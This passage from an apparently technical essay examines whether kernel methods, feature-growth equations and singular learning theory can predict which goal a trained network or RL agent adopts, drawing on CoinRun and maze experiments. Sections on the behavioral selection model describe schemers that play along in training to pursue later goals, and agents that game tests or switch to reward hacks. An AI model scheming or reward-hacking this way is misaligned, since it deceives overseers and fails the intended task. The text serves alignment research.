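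They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, the KL divergence between the real model's predictions and the linear model's was 0.54 without the penalty, roughly the difference between giving an answer a probability of 90% and 40%. A moderate penalty reduced the divergence to 0.43 and hardly affected accuracy. A strong one reduced it to 0.32 but lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. Very weak penalties made the approximation slightly worse. Even with the strong penalty, the divergence was 32 times the threshold that Scherlis and Belrose used for treating two networks as similar, so these linear models could easily be wrong about which of two goals a model would learn when neither is strongly favoured.

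Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to forecast results before fine-tuning. They used 32 training examples per task to calculate the kernel's condition number, which is roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A lower number should mean easier learning. When they fine-tuned the same two layers on four tasks, the condition numbers correctly ranked the tasks by error on new data, which a random ordering would do one time in 24. In one comparison, the calculation took about four minutes for a task on which fine-tuning took nearly 13 hours. But the condition number was a poor guide when they changed which parameters to train on a single task. For judging whether sentences are grammatical, it fell from 11,618 to 2,320 while accuracy stayed between 73.1% and 73.5%.

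These forecasts concern how well a model will learn a task, not which of two solutions it will learn. To predict a goal, a researcher would use the pretrained model's kernel to apply the formula for the trained output to conflict inputs, and compare the result with a few real fine-tuning runs. The comparison must include conflict inputs because the linear model could match the real runs on ordinary test data but fail on conflict inputs. The prediction is useful only if the approximation error on conflict inputs is smaller than the predicted margin. If the formula gives +0.22 and real outputs typically differ from it by 0.3, researchers can't use it to determine which goal the model will follow.

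### What on-policy reinforcement learning adds

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model learns from actions it has just chosen. The kernel still describes how each update affects the model's behaviour in other states. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula for how a small update changes the policy in states outside the batch. A researcher could use it to calculate how training on an episode with the coin on the right affects what the agent does when the coin is on the left. But in this setting, the model's behaviour affects both the size of the updates and the data it learns from.

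Suppose that in conflict states, going to the coin earns a reward of 1 and following the arrow earns nothing. The agent goes to the coin with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's output. Training on this reward increases z at an average rate of p(1 − p). If the agent were instead trained on correct answers, with log p as its objective, the rate would be 1 − p. When p is 0.01, learning from reward is 100 times slower, because the agent takes the rewarded action only once in 100 attempts on average. An early preference for the proxy can therefore last much longer than the supervised calculation implies.

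The agent's choices also determine which states it visits. If it follows arrows into corridors where arrow and coin always agree, the share of conflicts ε falls, and so does the eigenvalue that sets how fast it learns to resolve them. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) show in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* that in an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant as the data change, but the choice and order of batches strongly affect the final function. They analyse Q-learning, in which the network estimates future reward and can learn from old experience. They hold its targets fixed between updates. On-policy training of a language model would need a separate analysis.

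Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, analyses one small update at a time, so the kernel doesn't have to stay constant over the whole run. The kernel has two parts, one based on the similarity of the model's final features and the other on how those features change. The features of unrelated samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, which is quite high. If the similarity is never negative, rewarding a word that the model has just produced makes the first part of the kernel favour that word in every other context too. Since the model mostly produces words to which it already gives high probability, this tends to make it more confident in them, and in Tomihari's experiments the outputs did become less varied. If the intended goal and a proxy earn the same reward but lead to different wording or actions,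 the one that the model already follows more often will get more of these updates.

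## Modelling the course of training

The kernel formula for a trained network's output assumes that training does not change the network's features. If features grow during training, the fastest-growing one can remove the error that would have driven the others' growth. Predicting the result then requires modelling how training proceeds over time.

### Two cues with growing features

Take the coin and the arrow again, with strengths 1 and 0.8, always agreeing in training. This time, give each cue its own pathway of two weights, a and b, placed one after the other:

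f = a₁b₁ · s + a₂b₂ · 0.8 · p

Let u = ab be a pathway's gain, c the strength of its cue, and e = 1 − u₁ − 0.8u₂ the error that remains on a training input. Gradient descent on half the squared error changes each weight in proportion to its partner:

da/dt = c · b · e

db/dt = c · a · e

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the gain follows

du/dt = 2c · u · e

Each gain grows in proportion to itself, like money earning compound interest, and a stronger cue earns a higher rate. Both pathways share the same error, so it drops out when we compare them:

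log(u₂ ÷ its starting value) = 0.8 · log(u₁ ÷ its starting value)

Suppose both gains start at 10^(−4). Training ends when u₁ + 0.8u₂ = 1, and solving the two equations gives the coin about 0.885 of the credit and the arrow 0.115. On a conflict input the output is 0.885 − 0.115 = +0.77, compared with +0.22 in the fixed-feature calculation.

The coin's lead over the arrow grows gradually. The coin contributes 1.25 times as much as the arrow at the start, about four times as much at t = 3, and nearly eight times as much at the end. Most of this growth happens while training seems to be making little progress, since the output on training inputs is only about 0.05 at t = 3. By t = 7 it is 0.99.

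The result also depends on where the gains start, because a smaller start gives the difference in rates longer to compound:

| Starting gain | Arrow's share of the credit | Output on conflict inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | 39% | +0.22 |
| 10^(−2) | 25% | +0.50 |
| 10^(−4) | 11.5% | +0.77 |
| 10^(−6) | 5% | +0.90 |
| 10^(−8) | 2% | +0.96 |

Adding a third weight to each pathway makes the competition stronger. When the gains still start at 10^(−4), the arrow ends with only 0.6% of the credit.

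The number of weak proxies also matters less when features grow during training. With fixed features, 2,048 proxies of strength 1/32 would together take two thirds of the credit, and if they all conflicted with the coin at once, the output would be −0.33. With separate pathways starting at 10^(−4), each weak proxy has barely grown by the time learning the coin has removed the error. The proxies together get less than 1% of the credit, and the output in the same conflict is +0.98. The two theories therefore predict opposite behaviour from the same data. This makes the experiment a better test than the one with a single arrow, where both theories predict that agents go to the coin and differ only in the size of the output.

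When the proxy is the stronger cue, letting the features grow during training delays its correction. The fixed-feature model with an arrow of strength 2 and conflicts in 2% of the data switched to the coin at about t = 7.4. If the gains start at 10^(−4) and grow, the switch comes at about t = 35, because the arrow takes over while the coin's contribution is still below 1%, and from then on only the error on the rare conflict inputs drives the coin's growth. If the gains start at 10^(−8), the switch comes at about t = 66.

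### Where the equation comes from

The growth equation is a version of one that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived for networks without nonlinear units. Such a network can compute only a linear function of its input, however many layers it has, but its weights multiply one another, so it doesn't learn in a linear way. Saxe and colleagues split the relationship between inputs and correct answers into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. Starting from suitable weights, the gain of each mode obeys

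du/dt = 2u · (s − u)

Its solution is an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau and then a rapid rise. The time a network takes to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to s, so the network learns the strongest modes first.

To check this, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network and a nonlinear one on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a five-level branching tree. The equation approximated the learning curves of both networks reasonably well, although they warned that the fit for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem. According to Simon and colleagues, later work found that small starting weights, extra depth, noisier batches and penalties on large weights all strengthen the tendency to learn some parts of a task before others.

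Each mode has its own error, (s − u), so even a weak mode is eventually learned. The coin and the arrow instead share a single error, and once learning the coin has removed it, the arrow's pathway permanently stops growing.

The separate pathways are also an assumption about the architecture. In a fully connected linear network, two cues that always agree in training form a single mode. Every hidden unit's incoming weights then grow in the same direction, in the ratio 1 to 0.8, and the output on conflict inputs is again +0.22, even though the weights have changed a lot. An experimental result of +0.22 would therefore not prove that the features were fixed. The researcher would also have to check whether each cue had its own hidden units, for example by deleting units and seeing which cue the agent stopped responding to.

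### Features that starve each other

Nonlinear networks show the same competition. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a two-layer network with 500 ReLU units that learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, a different optimiser nor a different architecture got the network to use the vertical coordinate again. Once the network classifies an example correctly using the first feature, that example contributes almost no gradient for learning other features.

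How fast a feature is learned depends on how often it appears as well as how strong it is. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "gradient starvation", analyses a class in which one feature is always present and another appears only in some examples, and proves that the rarer feature is learned more slowly. In the growth equation, the gain of a cue that appears in half the examples grows at half the rate of one that is always present. If both gains start at 10^(−4), the rarer cue's gain has reached only about 0.01 by the time the constant cue's reaches 1.

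A network can thus come to rely on a proxy instead of the intended cue even if the proxy predicts the right answer less reliably, as Hermann and colleagues' theory of shortcuts also implies. In images, they changed how much of the picture the background covered, its colour and its spatial frequency, and each change affected how readily networks relied on it. The cues in their test data were known, but for new data researchers first need a way to score reliance on one cue against another. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) does this for pairs of features, such as the colour and shape of a digit. It restricts each feature to two values and takes half the difference between their scores.

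These results support the qualitative story, in which an early winner shuts out its rivals. But in none of them did anyone measure strengths before training and use them to forecast a conflict output like +0.77.

### Predicting when a network switches strategy

An early strategy blocks a later one only if it leaves no error. If some error remains, a more accurate strategy can keep growing and eventually take over. This happens in transformers that learn from examples in their input, and researchers have made numerical forecasts for this case.

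The log-odds formula from Wurgaft and colleagues, which has three fitted parameters, describes how a single network blends two strategies. The predicted output is a weighted average of the memorising and generalising answers, and the weight on memorising rises along an S-shaped curve during training. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of memorising therefore mean that every network's answers should lie four fifths of the way towards the memorising answer, rather than that 80 networks in 100 memorise. An agent can average two numbers, but it can't move towards the coin and away from it at the same time, so anyone who applies the formula to goals has to decide whether they are predicting a blend within each agent or the share of agents that learn each goal.

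Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a similar choice in a transformer with 2.65 million parameters. The network sees up to 16 examples that follow a hidden linear rule and has to predict the next answer. If training uses M different rules, it can memorise those M or use ridge regression, a general method that works for new rules too. The outcome depended on M:

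| Rules in training (M) | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Very few | Went straight to memorising |
| 16 to 128 | Approached the general method, then left it and memorised |
| 182 and 256 | Ended somewhere between the two |
| 362 or more | Reached the general method and stayed there |

They explain this with the free energy formula from singular learning theory, treating training steps as if they were extra data. Training should favour the general method early because it is simpler, then memorising later because it is more accurate. They checked the differences in accuracy and simplicity separately. As M grew, the gap in loss between the two methods shrank and the estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose. It passed the LLC of the general method at around the value of M where networks began to learn the general method before memorising.

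Carroll and colleagues fitted no parameters to the switch. They predicted the order of events and how that order changes with M, but not the step at which the switch happens. Unexpectedly, the LLC of memorising networks stopped rising above M = 32. Networks with 362 or more rules also never stopped using the general method, which was unexpected because the formula implies that enough data always favours the more accurate solution. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have lacked capacity, trained too briefly or lost the ability to change, or that SGD may differ from Bayesian inference here. Too little training is a plausible explanation, because Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising in networks that had seemed settled.

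Both studies consider two strategies each, while *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) considers four, in a task where each symbol in a sequence depends on the one before it. A network can memorise or generalise, and in either case it can use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs. The training loss levelled off near the values that particular strategies would achieve. With few sequences to memorise, for instance, the network briefly memorised using single symbols before it moved on to pairs. Such plateaus could help identify candidate goals, because an agent that pursues a proxy for part of its training should produce a similar plateau in its reward curve, at the level of reward that pursuing the proxy would earn.

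### The behavioral selection model

Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns of thought that lead to rewarded actions. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris base a theory of AI motivations on this principle in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They call any computation that influences an AI's actions a cognitive pattern, and they define a motivation as a cognitive pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about some result. To judge how well a motivation would do in training, they draw a causal graph of the process.

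Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from another model. Actions cause passed tests and good scores, which cause reward. Reward causes the patterns behind those actions to gain influence over the deployed AI, and that influence has further effects, such as long-term power or, for an AI that wants them, paperclips. A motivation's fitness is how much the actions it leads to cause it to have influence in deployment. Three families reach the maximum, or nearly:

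- Fitness-seekers want that influence, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that comes after it, such as paperclips, and so they seek influence as a means.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together happen to earn full reward. One might be to pass tests when there are tests, and another to please the scoring model.

An agent with the motive its designers intended often earns less than the maximum reward. For example, if some of the test cases are wrong, an agent that tries to write correct code earns less than one that tries to pass the tests.

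Several families tie on fitness, so Mallen and Shlegeris choose between them using all other factors, which they call "implicit priors". These include habits left over from pretraining, simplicity, speed, the number of goals that lead to scheming, and how prominent the intended motive is in the model's training text. Redwood Research's follow-up, *Fitness-Seekers*, adds that a schemer needs extra computation to check whether playing along still serves its long-term goal. If that check is never used in training, it might decay, leaving a plain fitness-seeker. But a circuit that never affects behaviour gets no gradient against it, so something else, such as a penalty on large weights, would have to remove it.

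### Writing the model as a growth equation

The post gives no equation for how patterns gain and lose influence, but biologists have a standard one for competing types. Let w be a pattern's share of the AI's behaviour, r its average reward and R the average reward of all the patterns together. Then

dw/dt = w · (r − R)

and the odds between patterns A and B after time t are

odds of A against B = (starting share of A ÷ starting share of B) × e^((r_A − r_B) · t)

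This has the same form as the odds formula for goal-selection arguments, with starting shares as the prior weights and accumulated reward as the fit. If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so odds that start at 3 to 1 stay at 3 to 1 however long training lasts.

The equation also shows why more training removes the effect of some implicit priors but not others, a distinction Mallen and Shlegeris draw in a footnote. Pretraining habits affect only the starting shares, so any difference in reward eventually outweighs them. A steady handicap, such as the decay of an unused circuit, lowers a pattern's growth rate throughout training, so its effect accumulates. A handicap of 0.001 cuts the pattern's odds by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000 units of time.

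Ordinary policy-gradient training, which adjusts an AI's parameters in the direction that raises average reward, behaves differently. Suppose each share is set by a number η, with w proportional to e^η, and training adjusts the η's. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed this case, in which

dη/dt = w · (r − R)

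The extra w is there because training learns about a pattern only when the pattern acts. For two patterns with the same reward r, subtracting one equation from the other gives

d/dt log(w_A ÷ w_B) = (w_A − w_B) · (r − R)

As long as a worse pattern survives, r is greater than R, so whichever of the two patterns is ahead pulls further ahead. Barzdukas and colleagues proved this and the less surprising result that every pattern with less than the maximum reward dies out.

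The effect can be large. Suppose an agent fails 90% of the time at first, and its successes come from an aligned pattern with a share of 6% and a misaligned one with a share of 4%. Both always succeed when they act. Solving the equations gives:

| Success rate | Aligned to misaligned | Aligned share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 90% | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
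| 99% | 12 to 1 | 92% |

If the starting shares were reversed, the misaligned pattern would end with 92%, and the reward curve would look the same. A researcher who could measure the two shares before reinforcement learning could test these numbers against the biologists' equation, which predicts 60% in every row.

Barzdukas and colleagues tested part of the theory on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They labelled the same multiple-choice questions either "A" or "B" and trained the model on a mixture of two characters. "Alice" answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and "Bob" does the reverse. The model then chose each name about half the time. Next, they applied reinforcement learning on A questions alone and rewarded only correct answers. The model came to answer almost always as Alice, and its accuracy, averaged over five seeds, rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and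 fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

This confirms that reward can select between existing patterns, and that the selected pattern also brings its bad behaviour in other contexts. But the researchers had built the patterns in and made them easy to tell apart by name. Alice also received more reward than Bob on A questions, so the experiment doesn't test whether one pattern's lead over another grows when both receive the same reward.

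### When fitness changes during training

The growth equations treat each pattern's reward as constant, but an AI also gets better at acting on its motives. *Physics of RL* extends the behavioral selection model to allow for this. In the extended model, the AI either reasons explicitly about how to get reward in each training environment or relies on habits specific to that environment. Each approach has a skill level that improves with use, and learning in one environment carries over to similar ones.

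If reasoning about reward helps from the start and transfers better than local habits, then training on more kinds of environment favours reward-seeking. In the simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to take over when its initial probability was lower, and the relationship was nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. This is the second kind of prediction described earlier, a threshold at which the preferred motive switches. No data support it yet, and the post's author calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that improving local habits does not help an AI that reasons about reward. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the burden of maintaining skills, which could favour a general motive over many separate habits, or count against a motive that is only added to them.

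### Objections to the behavioral selection model

The most serious objection to Mallen and Shlegeris's model is that its causal graph omits reflection, meaning an AI's own thinking about what it values. One commenter expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful systems. Mallen later agreed that it might be the dominant cause of AI motives and regretted not having stressed this. Mallen also compared AIs to people, whose motives are shaped heavily by culture as well as by natural selection, and expects something similar once AIs can remember and communicate well enough to pass ideas on. Mallen still considers the model quite predictive in the short to medium term.

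Another commenter asked what happens if AIs keep learning after deployment. Mallen suggested asking about influence at a particular time instead of influence in deployment generally. This seems right, and it means that a prediction must specify a date. Someone else pointed out that companies shape models' motives by training them on written descriptions of good character, and doubted that this fits a theory about reward. Mallen replied that the causal graph can represent any process that selects patterns, though the mechanism might be complicated.

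In a footnote, Mallen and Shlegeris observe that their definition of a motivation can describe any behaviour, since one can always posit a motive for taking exactly the action the AI took. They regard this as useful because it lets them treat goal-directed and habitual behaviour together. But no observation can refute the model until someone lists the competing patterns and estimates their starting shares and rewards. The "implicit priors" would settle the choice between schemers and the other two families, but nobody has put numbers on them.

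### If runs differ by accident

Mallen and Shlegeris say their model would also be of little help if training were strongly path dependent. For example, an AI might try a crude way of cheating early in training, get caught, and learn to avoid it, and so never discover a subtler version that would have gone unpunished and earned more reward. In the growth equations, every pattern with a positive share is always growing or shrinking, but in a real run the AI learns only from the responses it samples. If a pattern accounts for one response in a million and training samples 100,000 responses before the pattern's share changes, there is about a 90% chance that the pattern never appears, in which case its higher reward makes no difference.

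Chance matters most when two patterns are almost evenly matched. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, simulates an agent with two equally good actions that start with equal probability. Under the average equation, the probabilities stay equal. When the simulation learns from small samples, whichever action happens to come up more often at first gets reinforced, comes up more often still, and usually takes over. Runs from the same starting point therefore end in different places, and they spread out more with smaller batches and larger steps.

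Geodesic also simulates a choice between doing a task faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time, and a hack that always works. If the hack starts out rare enough, the agent first learns to be faithful and switches to the hack only after much more training. Under the biologists' equation, if a tenth of attempts are faithful at first and nearly all the rest fail, faithful attempts overtake failures in about 3 units of time. A hack that starts out a thousand times rarer than faithful attempts needs about 35 units to catch up with them. If the designers stopped at 10 units, the agent would look reliably faithful, but only because of when they stopped, since training favors the hack in the long run.

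Even when training is path dependent, someone who knows how the starting conditions vary can predict what share of agents will follow each cue. In the network with two growing cues, the arrow matches the coin if its gain starts about seven times higher. Suppose both starting gains vary independently across seeds, typically by a factor of 2.7 either way (a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm). About 7% of agents should then follow the arrow. If the typical factor is 7.4, the share rises to 23%. A hundred agents would be enough to tell these two forecasts apart.

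A researcher can also find out when in training chance decides which goal an agent learns. One way is to save each agent early in training, run the rest of its training ten times with the data in a new random order each time, and check whether the ten copies learn the same goal. If the copies agree far more often than agents trained from scratch do, the first part of training had already decided the outcome. Measurements of a saved agent might then predict which goal that particular agent will learn. In the two-cue network, the prediction would be exact, because the two gains at any moment determine the final division of credit.

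If the copies disagree, later chance events matter too, and even a correct theory can give only the probabilities of different outcomes. Companies usually train one large model at a time, so they would see only one of those outcomes. A model that turned out well would be weak evidence about the next one, even if the company reused the same data, reward and settings.

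## Running the test on a small reinforcement-learning agent

A small agent in a simple game takes only hours to train, so researchers can train hundreds of agents and count how many learn each goal. If the game is small enough, they can also calculate the best achievable reward exactly.

### How often the coin agent misses the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the coin-collecting agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels of CoinRun, a platform game. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which always lay next to the end wall. In the test levels, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin.

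In *CoinRun*, the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, slightly more than the 55.50% for random rightward moves. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin, so their rates aren't directly comparable, though their agents also did somewhat better than their baseline.

Moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent collect it far more often in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. But a small share of such levels isn't always enough. In a maze game with cheese in the upper right corner, the researchers gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though this often led it to the wrong square.

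Langosco and colleagues also checked which proxy the coin agent had learned. Running right and running to the end wall earn the same reward in training, so they made the wall permeable to tell the two apart. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values at the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change those values. A prediction about this agent's goal would have to specify whether it is about the agent's actions or its estimates of reward.

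### Training on the levels with the most regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that training can produce an agent that pursues a proxy goal if the proxy rarely conflicts with the intended goal. They scale rewards so that an agent's return in a level (its total discounted reward) is between 0 and 1. The two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels, meaning that some policy that is best for the proxy gets a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. Because training rarely finds a perfect policy, they assume it may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

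An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each conflict level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce this agent. If a share β of deployment levels are conflict levels, the agent can then fall short of the best average return by more than βC. For example, C could be 0.9, with conflict levels making up 1% of training levels and all deployment levels. An agent could then be within 0.01 of the best return in training and lose more than 0.9 in deployment.

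The proposed remedy is to minimise worst-case regret instead of average regret, where regret is how far a policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with worst-case regret of at most ε therefore has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the mixture met in deployment.

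The theorem about average return establishes only that misgeneralisation is possible. It doesn't determine which of the nearly optimal policies SGD will find, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they do not model inductive bias. They do measure how often conflict levels must appear in practice. In three kinds of maze, they varied the share of conflict levels from 0.001% to 10%:

- In one maze, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere.
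- In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. About 1% of levels with the two apart was enough to make agents go to the cheese.
- In the third, agents collect keys to open chests, and the proxy is to collect more keys than they need. This took about 10% again.

To reduce worst-case regret, the researchers used an adversary that stores levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains the agent on them more often. All versions of this method worked in the corner maze with 1% conflict levels, where ordinary training failed. The best version could also edit the stored levels and had access to each level's best achievable return. It prevented misgeneralisation in all three mazes at every nonzero share of conflict levels they tried.

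Weaker versions failed when conflict levels were so rare that the adversary seldom found one. In the key maze, one version estimated the best achievable return from the highest return the agent had obtained. Agents rarely do well by chance in levels with few chests, so these estimates were poor, and the method did worse than ordinary training. All versions also require that designers can train on conflict levels and reward the right behaviour there. Designers could not do this for an opportunity to seize power that they cannot stage.

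Nobody predicted the 10% and 1% thresholds. The theorem doesn't determine them, because ε is unknown and two agents with the same average return may pursue different goals. Predicting them would require a theory of how training trades off reward against some other property of the policy.

### Regret in place of loss

Elliott and colleagues supply such a theory for an idealised Bayesian learner by extending singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. Regret takes the place of loss, and complete episodes take the place of training examples. After n episodes, the learner gives the parameters w a weight proportional to

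e^(−n · Gₙ(w)) · φ(w)

Here φ is the prior density and Gₙ(w) estimates the regret of the policy with parameters w. Unlike ordinary data, the episodes depend on the policies the agent had while it was learning. Elliott and colleagues therefore multiply each episode's shortfall by a correction factor. If the policy that generated an episode had a 10% chance of producing it and the candidate policy has a 20% chance, the episode counts double. Calculating this factor requires only the two policies' action probabilities, because the environment's probabilities cancel.

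With these changes, they prove that a region's free energy has the same leading terms as before, n times the regret plus λ log n. The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting point. A game without chance meets this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy. A lottery violates it because a win earns more than the best expected return. For example, if a free ticket pays 10 one time in ten, the best expected return is 1, so a winning episode has a shortfall of −9.

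This assumption is enough for optimal policies. For suboptimal ones, which include every proxy that loses reward in training, the theorem also requires a condition on how much the regret estimates vary, which Elliott and colleagues say must be checked in each case. The theorem also applies only at local minima of the regret. The early policies in their experiment may not be local minima, since a mouse that ignores the cheese could lower its regret by moving up slightly more often whenever the cheese is directly above it.

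### A mouse that learns the corner first

Their environment, a simplified version of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze, is a 13-by-13 grid with a wall around the edge and no walls inside. This leaves 121 squares for a mouse and a piece of cheese. The mouse moves up, down, left or right. If it reaches the cheese on step T, it earns a reward of γ^(T−1), so delay reduces the reward more when the discount γ is lower. The cheese is in a random square in a share α of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. There are only 14,520 states, so the researchers could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

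Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. They used four values of α (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) and three of γ (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99), with 14 or 15 seeds for each of the 12 combinations. The mice typically went through a series of distinct policies, with long plateaus and fairly rapid switches between them. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, they trained 25 mice and estimated the LLC at six points in each phase. The last column gives regrets calculated from the rules of the grid for a mouse that follows each policy exactly.

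| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate (standard deviation) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 (5.7) | 0.513 |
| Middle | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 (47.0) | 0.373 |
| Final | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 (85.2) | 0 |

The middle phase shows where these regrets come from. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse's path is optimal. When the cheese is in a random square, the mouse finds it only if it lies on a shortest path to the corner, which happens 29% of the time. The mouse's average return in these episodes is 0.260, which is 0.622 below the best possible average of 0.882. These episodes make up 60% of the total, so the regret is 0.6 × 0.622 = 0.373.

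In every setting, the early phase began soon after training started. The middle phase came later when γ was higher, and some mice skipped it. No mouse entered it when γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7.

### What happens if training stops early

In the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, the mouse had not reached the final phase after 2,000 gradient steps. A designer who stopped there would have an agent that runs to the corner and finds randomly placed cheese less than a third of the time. More training would have corrected this. As in Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' argument about shortcuts, a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler policy until it has enough experience to outweigh the better policy's greater complexity, so the agent can learn this proxy even when the optimiser works properly.

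In this case the designer would have seen a problem in the reward, since the mouse's average return was only about 0.49 out of a possible 0.86. The problem is harder to see when conflicts are rarer. If the cheese were in a random square in only 1% of episodes, the same policy would have a regret of 0.006, which is easy to miss on a reward curve. If the LLCs stayed the same, the final policy would overtake the middle one after about 90 times as many episodes as at 60%.

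This suggests that the thresholds Abdel Sadek and colleagues found depend partly on how long they trained their agents. When they trained for much longer in the maze with the dish, ordinary training became slightly more robust.

### What the theory predicted in advance

Before running their tests, Elliott and colleagues use the theory to predict that regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that the LLC should rise at each drop. Their results support both predictions. The plateaus are weak evidence for singular learning theory, because researchers had already seen them in reinforcement learning, and Saxe and colleagues' equation for linear networks also produces them. The rise in the LLC is a more specific prediction. But by almost any definition, a policy that uses the cheese's location is more complex than one that ignores it, so other simplicity theories would probably also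 predict that the agent learns the simpler policy first.

The estimated LLC doesn't simply mirror the regret. If it did, each unit of regret that training removed would add the same amount to the LLC at both switches. Elliott and colleagues found that this amount clearly differed between the switches in the 23 runs that went through all three phases (p = 0.0001). The overall size of the weights couldn't explain the steps in the LLC either, since it rose steadily throughout training.

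During the second half of the final phase, the LLC estimate gradually fell although the policy hardly changed, which was not among the predictions. Elliott and colleagues explain the fall as SGD moving towards simpler ways of representing the same policy. This explanation fits the theory, but they offered it after seeing the curves.

They also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the middle and final policies are both optimal and so have zero regret. The switch between them was still often visible as a spike in the LLC or a change in its slope. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to distinguish goals that produce the same behaviour in every available test. However, these estimates varied much more, both within and between runs, so they would be a poor way to tell which of the two policies a particular mouse had learned.

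### When the switches should have happened

Elliott and colleagues did not use their theory to predict when the switches would happen, but the numbers in the table are enough to do so. The critical sample size n* depends on the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret:

- early to middle: n*/log n* = 97.8/0.140 ≈ 700, so n* ≈ 6,100 episodes
- middle to final: n*/log n* = 202.5/0.373 ≈ 543, so n* ≈ 4,600 episodes

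Each gradient step used at least 9,600 episodes. Taken literally, the formula therefore puts both switches within the first step of training.

In an appendix, Elliott and colleagues fit an equation to the observed time of the first switch:

gradient steps = −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 this gives about 990 steps, which is at least 9.5 million episodes and more than 1,500 times the calculated number. This gap alone wouldn't refute the theory, because nobody knows how the idealised learner's sample size relates to the number of SGD steps. A researcher could estimate a conversion factor from the first switch and use it to predict the second.

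But no conversion factor can correct the predicted order. The second switch has the smaller critical size, so by the time the middle policy overtakes the early one, the final policy has already overtaken both. With these numbers, the posterior should jump straight from the early policy to the final one at about 5,000 episodes, yet 23 of the 25 mice went through the middle phase.

Errors in the LLC estimates may explain this. A Bayesian learner would favour the middle policy for a while if that policy's LLC were below about 110 instead of the estimated 126, and estimates for networks like this could easily be wrong by that much. But the LLC would have to be about 78 or less for the second switch to come twice as late as the first. The terms that the formula leaves out could also matter, the middle policy might not be a local minimum, or SGD might pass through policies that a Bayesian learner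 would skip.

The effect of α is another problem. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6, with γ at 0.98, widens the regret gap between the early and middle policies. If the LLCs don't change, the first switch should then come about 19% sooner, and Elliott and colleagues expected a higher α to encourage it. But according to their fitted equation, the switch comes about 16% later. A higher γ delays the switch, as they expected.

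The fitted equation matches the data very well, with an R² of 0.993 and errors of at most 9.1%. But its three coefficients were chosen after the results were known, and it includes neither regret nor the LLC. It could now be used to forecast new runs. For example, it predicts a first switch at about 1,170 steps for α = 0.5 and γ = 0.985. If new runs matched this, they would confirm that the equation works between the settings already tried, but they would not support singular learning theory.

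The experiment is therefore good evidence that training in this grid moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, but it isn't evidence that the free energy formula can predict when an agent will stop pursuing a proxy goal.

### Designing a better test

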